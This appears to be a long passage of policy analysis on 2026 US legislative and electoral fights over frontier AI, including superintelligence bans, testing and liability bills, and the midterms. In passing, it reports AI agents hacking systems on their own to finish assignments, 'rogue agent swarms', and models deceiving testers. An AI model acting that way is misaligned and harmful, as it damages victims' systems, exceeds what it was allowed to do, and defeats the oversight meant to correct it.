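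Sanders and Casar still cast Big Tech billionaires as the enemy. Sanders said that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" must not be allowed to decide humanity's future, according to his Senate office. In a social media post promoting the ban, Casar wrote that he would not gamble "your job, your freedom, or your life" on technology that a few billionaires admit they cannot control. The appeal to voters mentions jobs, but the bill's conditions do not. Judged by what its operative clauses restrict, the bill was the clearest limit on frontier AI that either Hawley or Sanders had introduced.

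Sanders still held to his economic demands but had already put them into other bills. Because they are separate, a legislator who dislikes public ownership of AI companies can still vote for the ban, but a union has no contract standard or fund to win by supporting it. The department could perhaps address jobs later, since the sponsors describe its purpose broadly as safeguarding the public from the dangers of AI. A secretary who counted unemployment among those dangers might try to write labor rules, and companies would sue.

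The condition for lifting the pause has a different weakness. As the sponsors describe it, it requires rules but not evidence that they work. A secretary who wanted to end the pause quickly could publish a short set of lenient rules and approve whatever the companies submitted. That is a realistic worry with a president who told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The permanent bans would remain in force, but the same administration would be responsible for enforcing them.

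A cautious secretary could have the opposite effect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A similar schedule would stop the largest training runs for about two and a half years. That delay would at least give officials time to work on the danger itself, unlike the delay in a bill that waits for a jobs fund.

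### Support from inside the laboratories

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

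The two men give different reasons. Cerón Uribe's argument requires only that the range of possible outcomes be very wide, so someone who thought catastrophe had a 10% chance could accept it. Scholz thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome. Their endorsements fit poorly with Acemoglu's suspicion that talk of superintelligence is marketing, since the bill threatens their employers with dissolution. But the two chose to speak out, and their views do not show what most of their colleagues think.

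Casar also cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it. Support for prison terms, or for a ban that may cover models people already use, could be quite different.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, worries about superintelligence but did not endorse the ban. He said the sponsors "deserve credit" for taking the danger seriously, but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal on AI. Sanders responded to the charge of alarmism by saying he would rather be called an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

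### Criticism of the ban's scope

Schlangen's main objection in Reason, a libertarian magazine, is that the bill punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. This is weak as a general objection, because governments already forbid people to keep some dangerous materials at home, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and it might be impossible to punish a company after it had lost control of a superintelligence. The objection is much stronger against the precursor clause, because the words "could lead to" connect a present ability to a distant and uncertain outcome, and nearly every improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence in some sense.

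A defender of the bill can answer that the ban has to begin before superintelligence exists. If recursive self-improvement is fast, officials who wait until a system exceeds people in most domains may be too late to stop it. That is a good reason to ban some precursors, but it does not show that these six are the right ones, or that a single instance of deception should count the same as automating a research laboratory.

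He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Twenty years is a harsh sentence for a researcher who misjudged what a training run would produce, especially under such a vague law. But a rule that punished only intent would apply to almost no one, because developers rarely set out to build a model that deceives them and often learn what a model can do only after training it. Punishing recklessness also reduces the incentive not to test, since a developer who knew the danger and refused to test for it could be guilty. Congress could reserve the longest sentences for people who intended to build a banned system and punish recklessness less severely.

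### Government power and politicization

In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman write that the bill "envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation", and rank its measures among the most radical in any American bill. Control on this scale has at least one precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the only lawful owner of fissile material, the fuel for nuclear weapons. But the comparison also supports the critics, because hardly anyone needed plutonium in 1946, while millions of people use AI.

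Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, written after the first announcement, accepts that advanced AI could threaten freedom and security but doubts that Washington can manage it. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025 and Amtrak's operating deficit, but concedes that neither proves a regulator would fail. Its second, stronger objection is that a cabinet department that decides which systems may proceed could favor the administration's friends and obstruct its enemies.

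A ban written into law partly protects against political abuse because it gives officials less discretion than a license they can grant or withhold, but the broad precursor clause restores much of that discretion. If every leading model displays a banned characteristic, every leading developer is breaking the law, and the administration can choose which one to prosecute. A president could leave a loyal company alone and threaten a critical one with dissolution. Narrower definitions would reduce this risk and also avoid accidentally criminalizing ordinary software. The advisory board would help less, since the sponsors describe it as giving advice.

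### The China objection

Trump argues that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. Casar told NPR that whoever crosses the finish line in this race falls off "a steep, deadly cliff", so there is nothing to win. His reply works for people who believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but not for those who think it would be controllable and decisive, or who worry about Chinese military AI that falls well short of it. Many of the systems the pause would stop also fall well short of superintelligence.

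Casar also said that Chinese models train on American ones, so strict American rules combined with export controls would slow both countries. If Chinese developers do depend on American progress, a pause would leave them with less to copy. But they would keep what they had already copied, and a long enough pause would give them a reason to stop depending on American models.

He also rejected waiting for a treaty, which some people in the industry want before any mandatory pause. He said guardrails at home are "the best way to show we are serious". The United States would give up some bargaining power by pausing first, because it could no longer offer the pause in exchange for a Chinese one. It could still offer to lift export controls, or threaten to end the pause if China refused. Sanders cited the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can make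 such deals. Both governments had something to give up and ways to check what the other had destroyed. Inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can find copies of an AI model.

### What the revised definition fixes

The later definition addresses one serious objection to the first summary, that it would have outlawed human-level AI as superintelligence. It also removes the vague reference to undermining the government. A company that wanted to build a system as good as a good accountant at accounting, and no better than people in most other fields, could now argue that the ban on superintelligence did not apply.

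Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" does not affect the precursor clause, which can still cover the same company if its system helps to design AI or deceives a tester. It also does not affect the objections about recklessness, political control of the department or China, since none of those depends on where the law sets the threshold for superintelligence. The bill was already unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and the new wording gave Republicans little more reason to vote for it.

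## September and October 2026: shared alarm, different remedies

Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other in a Washington ballroom on 15 September 2026, eight days before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The Future of Life Institute, which had released the Statement on Superintelligence the previous October, organized the event and called it the Pro-Human Assembly. Nearly 300 people came, according to WKAR, including actors, clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The institute had issued 33 principles for its "pro-human" movement in March, one of which was that humans must remain in charge of AI.

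Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on which ones. Sanders wanted a treaty and a ban, and Bannon wanted the president to cut China off. Two weeks later, at a Senate hearing, Hawley proposed lawsuits and prosecutions.

### Sanders and Bannon on China

Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and escape human control. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). He called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their summit the following week. Like the bill, the treaty would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also backed a pause on advanced AI.

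Bannon shared Sanders's view of the executives. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," he said. But he wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, giving the party no chips and no "free ride off American technology".

Sanders's treaty would be hard to combine with Bannon's quarantine of China. The treaty needs Xi's consent, and probably inspections, while the quarantine needs neither. If the United States had already cut off China's supply of chips, it would have less to offer in return for a Chinese pause, although it could offer to lift the restrictions. Sanders and Bannon could both support tighter chip controls, since the Sanders and Casar bill would also use export controls against countries that try to build superintelligence. But Sanders would presumably relax the controls in exchange for a treaty, whereas Bannon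 wants to cut China off so that the United States has time to write its own rules.

Bannon's demand that laboratories expel Chinese nationals could also help China. KMUW's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were working at American companies or universities in 2019. Years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Many of those sent home would probably join Chinese laboratories and take their knowledge with them. The United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile program.

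### Bannon's program and the statement he signed

Bannon told the Assembly that Congress would take too long and that slowing AI down would require "executive action". In an interview with NPR that week, he called on the president to act immediately while Congress worked on a law. He wanted a regulator, perhaps like the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw nuclear power after the Second World War. He told the Assembly "We're not doomers", and he wanted to slow AI development while the government wrote rules, but not to halt it in the United States.

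Eleven months earlier he had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it (quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). The two positions are compatible because the prohibition would still let American companies develop weaker systems.

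They are harder to reconcile in practice. Somebody must decide where to stop and have the power to refuse permission if superintelligence is to be prevented while other development continues. Bannon's regulator could do that, but he has not said that it would. He compared it to the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Congress abolished that commission in the 1970s, partly because those jobs conflicted. An AI commission that also had to keep America ahead of China would face a similar conflict.

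A bigger difficulty is the order of Bannon's program. The statement's prohibition would come first and stay until its conditions were met, whereas Bannon would cut China off first. "We can then take our time and set up a regulatory apparatus," he told NPR. Read strictly, that order would delay American regulation for as long as smugglers kept getting chips into China, even if that took three years.

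His reasoning answers the most common objection to an American slowdown, that China would overtake the United States. If China fell several years behind, Congress could regulate without that fear. But American laboratories also race one another and would keep racing without a close Chinese competitor, so the extra time would be useful only if something slowed them down too.

Relying on the president would probably widen the gap between the program's two halves. A president can tighten limits on chip exports under existing law but has no clear power to forbid an American company from training a model, so executive action could achieve much of the quarantine but very little of the prohibition. It would also depend on Trump, who had dismissed the danger the day before the Assembly. Bannon said, "This is one we're going to have to disagree on."

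He may still support the ban he signed, but in September he called most urgently for separation from China. A limit on American superintelligence would have to wait for that separation, or Congress would have to add one later.

### Hawley's push for a vote

Hawley began the month by campaigning for the testing bill he and Blumenthal had introduced a year earlier. In a letter to congressional leaders, the two senators wrote that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about what agents could do to computer networks. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they added, according to Solender. This campaign addressed frontier risks much more directly than Hawley's June essays, which had left out the testing bill.

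The leaders did not schedule a vote. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, and the House was about to recess for six weeks, until after the election. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found senators in both parties who expected no progress. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business such as the budget and asked, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" Warner, Hawley's partner on the layoff-reporting bill, said Congress never acted until it had "a holy heck moment".

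On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate homeland security subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Chris Painter, who runs METR, said that agents now work too fast for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI to monitor other AI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted evaluators to work inside the companies during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That would cover unreleased models, which fall outside the testing bill's bar on release.

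Hawley focused on who should pay. According to MeriTalk, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and complained of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". Blumenthal, not Hawley, urged the senators to support the testing bill.

One hearing is not enough to show that Hawley had given up on testing, especially since he had just asked for a vote. Liability also suits his uncertainty about whether AI will end the world, because a senator with such doubts can still believe that a company should pay when its agents crash a hospital's systems, and can ask for votes from colleagues who share those doubts.

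### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley had outlined the plan in a Washington Post op-ed the day before the hearing. On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it as the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would work as follows:

- A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
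- An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could go to court to block a developer or operator that commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offense.

The bill targets a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which generally requires intent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that an agent that breaks into a server to finish an assignment has no intent in the usual legal sense, and the company may not know about the break-in. Victims can already sue for negligence or a defective product, but prosecutors have little basis for charging a company that meant no harm.

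The words "had reason to know", like the recklessness standard in the Sanders and Casar bill, make it riskier for a developer to avoid testing, because a company that ignored obvious signs could still be guilty.

Hawley's public case was simpler than the bill. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports him saying that every company that makes a faulty product has to pay for the harm. That resembles strict liability, where a victim need not prove carelessness. Under the bill, liability depends instead on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which companies could dispute for years. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

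Hawley had already proposed liability for AI harms in 2025. In the same week that he introduced the testing bill, he and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That bill covers a much wider range of harm, including emotional distress, than the 2026 bill, which adds criminal penalties.

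RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that the plan would discourage American AI development during a race with China. It compares the bill to making a carmaker pay for a bank robbery because the robbers drove one of its cars. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal directs an agent to attack someone, but it fails for the Hugging Face attack, which no human directed. That attack is more like a brake failure, for which carmakers already have to pay.

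The bill comes closest to limiting frontier AI where it lets attorneys general block companies, because a court order could in principle stop a developer from running a dangerous agent. Florida's attorney general is already seeking a stronger order under existing law. Dickinson Wright reports that he has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If he won, the consumer-protection lawsuit would impose a limit that Congress has not passed, but only on OpenAI.

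### What a developer would expect to pay

Liability restrains a developer by making accidents expensive, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause damage *D*, and the company can pay at most *W*, its expected payment is *p* × *D* or *p* × *W*, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion and is considering two safeguards, each costing $28 million a year (both figures are invented). One makes its agents less likely to crash a hospital network, and the other makes them less likely to cause a national disaster. Suppose also that every victim sues and wins.

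| | Hospital crash | National disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | $1 billion | $5 trillion |
| Yearly probability without the safeguard | 4% | 0.1% |
| Yearly probability with the safeguard | 1% | 0.05% |
| Expected damage prevented each year | $30 million | $2.5 billion |
| Expected payment saved each year | $30 million | $25 million |

The company buys the hospital safeguard because it costs $28 million and saves the company $30 million. It declines the other safeguard, which would save it only $25 million but prevent about 83 times as much expected damage. The company goes bankrupt whether a disaster costs $50 billion or $5 trillion. If the disaster killed everyone, the company would pay nothing, because no one would be left to sue it.

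So liability is weakest against the danger that Hawley said he could not assess. His plan deals with most of the important risks if he is right to doubt that danger, but it gives companies only a small part of the incentive they need if the warnings are correct.

Even the hospital calculation assumes that victims can find out whose agent attacked them. In May 2026 an attack using hundreds of software packages hit RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Independent researchers later tied it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright. If victims could trace only half of such attacks, the hospital safeguard would save the company $15 million instead of $30 million and would no longer be worth buying. A duty to report incidents would therefore make liability more effective.

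Criminal penalties partly address the problem of companies that cannot pay, because a company's bankruptcy does not keep its executives out of prison. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". But because prison sentences have a maximum, an executive who would serve ten years for crashing a hospital might serve the same ten years for crashing the national power grid.

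### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Legal scholars call a defendant who cannot pay full damages "judgment-proof", and have proposed ways to make such defendants take large risks seriously. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a smaller AI accident shows that the developer was also risking a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened.

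In the example, a 0.1% annual chance of a $5 trillion disaster leaves about $4.95 billion a year in expected damage that nobody could collect. If the same weakness causes the hospital crashes, and these have a 4% chance of happening each year, a court would have to add about $124 billion to each hospital judgment to make up the difference. The company has only $50 billion. If hospital crashes were five times as common, the court would need to add about $25 billion, which the company could pay. The method works best when many small accidents are likely before a large one.

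Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. On a $1 billion hospital judgment, that would usually keep punitive damages below $10 billion.

Compulsory insurance makes the company pay before any accident. Suppose a law required $500 billion of cover. At a 0.1% annual chance of disaster, a fair premium would be $500 million a year, and the safeguard would halve the premium. The company would then spend $28 million to save $250 million. An insurer would have good reason to inspect the company's systems before setting a price.

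If no insurer would cover a model, the company could not legally run it, and the insurance law would in effect limit frontier AI. But insurers price most risks from past claims, and there are none for superintelligence. They also could not pay for a $5 trillion disaster. American law has dealt with a similar problem at nuclear plants since 1957 by requiring insurance and capping what the industry owes for an accident. Congress is left to decide who pays for the rest.

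MeriTalk's description of the Hawley and Murphy bill mentions neither remedy. An insurance requirement would be the more useful addition, because it would not depend on a smaller accident happening first.

### Why Hawley and Bannon distrusted an industry slowdown

On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, and Altman and Musk supported him. Hawley and Bannon feared superintelligence, but they were suspicious of the proposal because the companies they blamed for the danger were now offering to manage it.

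Hawley said that the executives also supported measures that would exempt them from antitrust law, let them work together and give them a role in writing the rules. "No to them colluding any further," he told the hearing. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Two laboratories that agreed to hold back their next models for six months would risk a lawsuit even if safety were their only reason. Hawley fears that an exemption for safety would let the same executives discuss prices, customers and engineers' pay.

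Rules written by the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers. Bannon told NPR that regulation could give the largest laboratories a competitive "moat" while shifting financial risk onto the public. If a rule required every developer to spend $50 million a year on audits, for example, the expense would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but all of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million. The large company might happily accept the expense if it kept the start-up out.

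The executives' disagreements fit this suspicion fairly well. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down the fear of runaway AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A slowdown could keep Meta behind its rivals and reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. But the pattern would look much the same if Amodei and Altman were sincerely frightened, and their proposals could be good even if they were self-interested. Almost any safety rule costs small companies proportionately more, including the licensing Hawley himself proposed in 2023.

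There is also a good case for letting the companies coordinate. Suppose two developers would each prefer a joint six-month pause to a race, but a company that pauses alone would lose $10 billion in sales to the other. Neither can rely on its rival to stop, so both keep racing. An enforceable agreement would solve this, but antitrust law discourages them from making one. Coordination could also help companies learn from each other's incidents. Painter told senators that the wider industry could have learned more from the Hugging Face attack if companies had been more open about it.

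Congress could meet some of Hawley's objections with a narrow exemption that covers only pauses and safety information, requires a government official to attend the discussions, forbids any talk of prices and expires after a year. The companies would still decide when to stop and resume, unless the official could overrule them.

A law imposing the pause would better answer Hawley's complaint, because companies need no antitrust exemption to obey a statute and would not be setting its terms. The Sanders and Casar bill would impose a pause. Of Hawley's bills, one would test models and the other would punish hacking. Liability might persuade each company to slow down for its own sake, but the incentive is weak for the largest disasters, which are the main reason for a joint pause. Rejecting the industry's slowdown without mandating one would let the race continue, though victims could sue more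 easily afterward.

### Trump's answer and its pull on Republicans

Trump replied to Amodei's proposal in a social media post on 14 September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Bannon, by contrast, thought the companies wanted rules because they would profit from them. Trump also called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and likened it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

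On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, Trump offered technology companies an alternative. Executives of six companies signed a one-page White House accord committing their companies to internal controls, safety audits and outside evaluations. Trump called the arrangement self-policing and promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

The accord includes some useful precautions, but it is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor models during training as well as deployment, and to prevent them from hacking. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. The accord comes close to the industry-led oversight that Hawley and Bannon had warned about, and it has no mandatory pause.

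On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027. Its stated purpose was to keep America in the lead.

Trump's position influenced Republicans, but not all of them repeated it. Speaker Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, preferred a voluntary framework. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, praised Trump's approach but said Congress would eventually need at least "light touch" regulation, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). At Hawley's hearing, Scott and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, though Ernst acknowledged people's fears. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, harm to children and ways to make companies report incidents. John Kennedy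 of Louisiana had his own bill to require a shutdown mechanism.

Trump could veto a limit on frontier AI, and Johnson could keep it off the House floor, so Republicans who might vote for one had to consider whether to oppose the president for a bill that would probably fail. The Ratepayer Protection Act gave them an easier way to respond to voters' unease. WKAR described it as an attempt to shield households from higher electricity costs caused by data centers, and in mid-September the House was preparing to vote on it. Republican leaders made time for this bill on a present harm in the same week that they declined to schedule Hawley's testing bill.

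## November and December 2026: the midterm elections and plans for the new Congress

The Republican leaders who had declined to schedule Hawley's testing bill lost their majorities on 3 November 2026. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Democrats would have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of the superintelligence ban, the testing bill and the GUARD Act would have to reintroduce them. Trump remains president and can veto any bill Congress passes.

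### AI's part in the result

The main evidence that AI affected the vote is an NBC News exit poll. In it, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%, the figure many commentators quoted. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

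NBC's question combined AI and data centers, so voters could have answered "major" because they were angry about an electricity bill, had lost a job to a chatbot or feared extinction. Voters who wanted more AI could have given the same answer, but they were probably rare, since two-thirds of those polled thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The 56% figure therefore doesn't measure how many voters want a limit on superintelligence, or how many changed their vote because of AI.

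The local ballot measures offered a clearer choice, but on a different subject, data centers. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) puts the count at 40 of 41. The one defeat in the smaller count was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, according to *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (The Free Press Journal).

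The results were lopsided, but the electorates were small. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on the 47 measures, 77% of them for restriction, while some results were still coming in. That is fewer than 6,000 votes per measure on average, whereas more than 100 million people voted in each of the two previous midterms. Ohio had 21 of the measures. The measures also appeared only where somebody already cared enough about data centers to put one on the ballot.

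Many of the measures were modest, and they deal with power, land and local consent. Several apply only to data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. Votes on them could not measure opinion on superintelligence, because a resident kept awake by cooling fans can support a cap and still want the most powerful AI possible built elsewhere. National Law Review expects existing centers to face less competition and command higher rents. If so, the measures would help established owners, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez construction ban probably would.

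Gina Hinojosa's victory in the Texas governor's race could matter more to frontier AI. She promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers, and Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data center capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal, citing Reuters. A halt there would block far more computing than a cap in an Ohio township, although companies could move projects to other states.

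Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, also found that at least 47 winning candidates for Congress had backed a federal data center moratorium, and that 17 of them took seats from Republicans. But they did not compare these candidates with Democrats who had not backed a moratorium, or count the supporters who lost. Democrats gained at least 40 House seats, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Many of the 47 might therefore have won without backing a moratorium.

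### William Lawrence in Michigan

William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won Michigan's 7th district, around Lansing. His campaign started from local opposition to data centers and later included a call for a pause on AI itself. In the Democratic primary he called for a 12-month federal moratorium on new data centers and joined residents fighting particular sites. Companies were operating or proposing 12 centers in the district, according to Common Dreams' *‘Organized People Can Beat Organized Money’* (2026). He won the August primary with nearly 44% of the vote against two centrists, despite more than $4.5 million in outside spending to defeat him or help his opponents.

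In September he released a plan called "Stop Tech Overreach". It would pause the development of advanced AI as well as data centers, set safety requirements for new models, and tax AI companies' profits to pay for jobs such as caring for the elderly and restoring wetlands. He accused the companies of forcing their way into towns to build "a mass unemployment machine" that experts feared could wipe out humanity, according to Michigan Public's *Will Lawrence rolls out plan for regulating Big Tech, data centers* (2026).

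His opponent, the Republican representative Tom Barrett, did not defend the industry. Barrett's strategist said that the two candidates shared many concerns about AI and that Barrett was exploring international treaties on advanced systems. Barrett had also co-sponsored a bill to require parental consent before minors use chatbots. The candidates disagreed most clearly about data centers, which Barrett wanted to leave to local governments. Lawrence attacked Barrett for voting for the House budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

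Barrett led for most of election night, but Lawrence overtook him at about two in the morning. Data centers could have made the difference in such a close race, but so could many other factors. CBS News' *Progressive William Lawrence beats GOP Rep. Tom Barrett in key Michigan district* notes that Lawrence also campaigned on the cost of living. Barrett called 2026 the worst year for Republicans in decades.

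At a press conference the day after the election, Lawrence named restraining the defense budget and regulating data centers as his policy priorities. Michigan Public's *Barrett concedes to Lawrence as Democrats net another battleground victory* (2026) does not list the pause on advanced AI among them. One press conference is weak evidence of what he will do in office, but his local allies united over data centers, and he could give them most of what they want with a law that regulates construction without restricting AI models.

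### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, also combined frontier safety with help for workers. He wanted independent testing of frontier models and possibly a kill switch. In April he proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier companies to compensate people displaced by AI. He lost the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district to Micah Lasher by about 39% to 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

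The AI industry spent heavily on both sides. Leading the Future, a group funded by the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $8 million to defeat Bores. Public First, which Amodei helps to fund, spent $15 million supporting him. Lasher also had at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the endorsement of the district's longtime representative. He didn't campaign as an ally of the industry, and in his victory speech he promised to ignore both AI companies on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". His win is therefore poor evidence that voters rejected Bores's message.

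Bores is an awkward populist because he once worked for the data company Palantir and relied on money tied to an AI company. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, in a March primary, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). People who want strict rules on frontier AI and people who run against Big Tech sometimes back different candidates.

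Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, compared with 41 of the 48 supported by Leading the Future. The industry group's higher success rate means little because the group gave money to many candidates in safe seats.

### The dispute over a select committee

Democrats agreed after the election that AI should be a priority, but disagreed about which committees should handle it. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, a special panel that would cover the whole subject. He told both candidates for Senate leader that their party had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, supported a joint committee of both chambers. On 1 December he lost to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

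Senators who would lose jurisdiction over AI were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who is expected to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV. Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea either. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

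Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had run into the same problem when he proposed a House select committee in early 2025. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees feared he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away". His later experience illustrates the case for a select committee. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it into separate bills to avoid this, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

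A select committee would not help if it could only hold hearings, because the existing committees could still stop a limit on frontier AI. If it could also send bills to the floor, party leaders' choice of chair would matter a great deal. More than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to choose committee chairs who support binding rules, oppose federal preemption and refuse money from technology super PACs. Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries*, reports that neither leader had responded.

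### The FRONTIER Act and recursive self-improvement

Obernolte and Trahan put the safety provisions of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about the models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organizations. The Commerce Secretary could also order an emergency suspension of a model's development, release or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

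The emergency power is a limit on frontier AI, and it covers models that a company has never released. But its use depends on a secretary who serves the president, and on whether a danger counts as "imminent". A laboratory whose models are steadily improving their successors might not look like an imminent danger until the government had very little time to act.

After the election, Trahan began reworking the bill, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe. The new version would require companies to disclose their use of recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. Officials could then learn how much of a company's research its own models were doing, which is hard to see from outside. An audit could give the secretary grounds for an emergency order, if that power remains in the bill, but would not itself stop the research.

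Two Democrats want to ban AI development that Trahan would subject to audits. Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and to create an independent safety agency.

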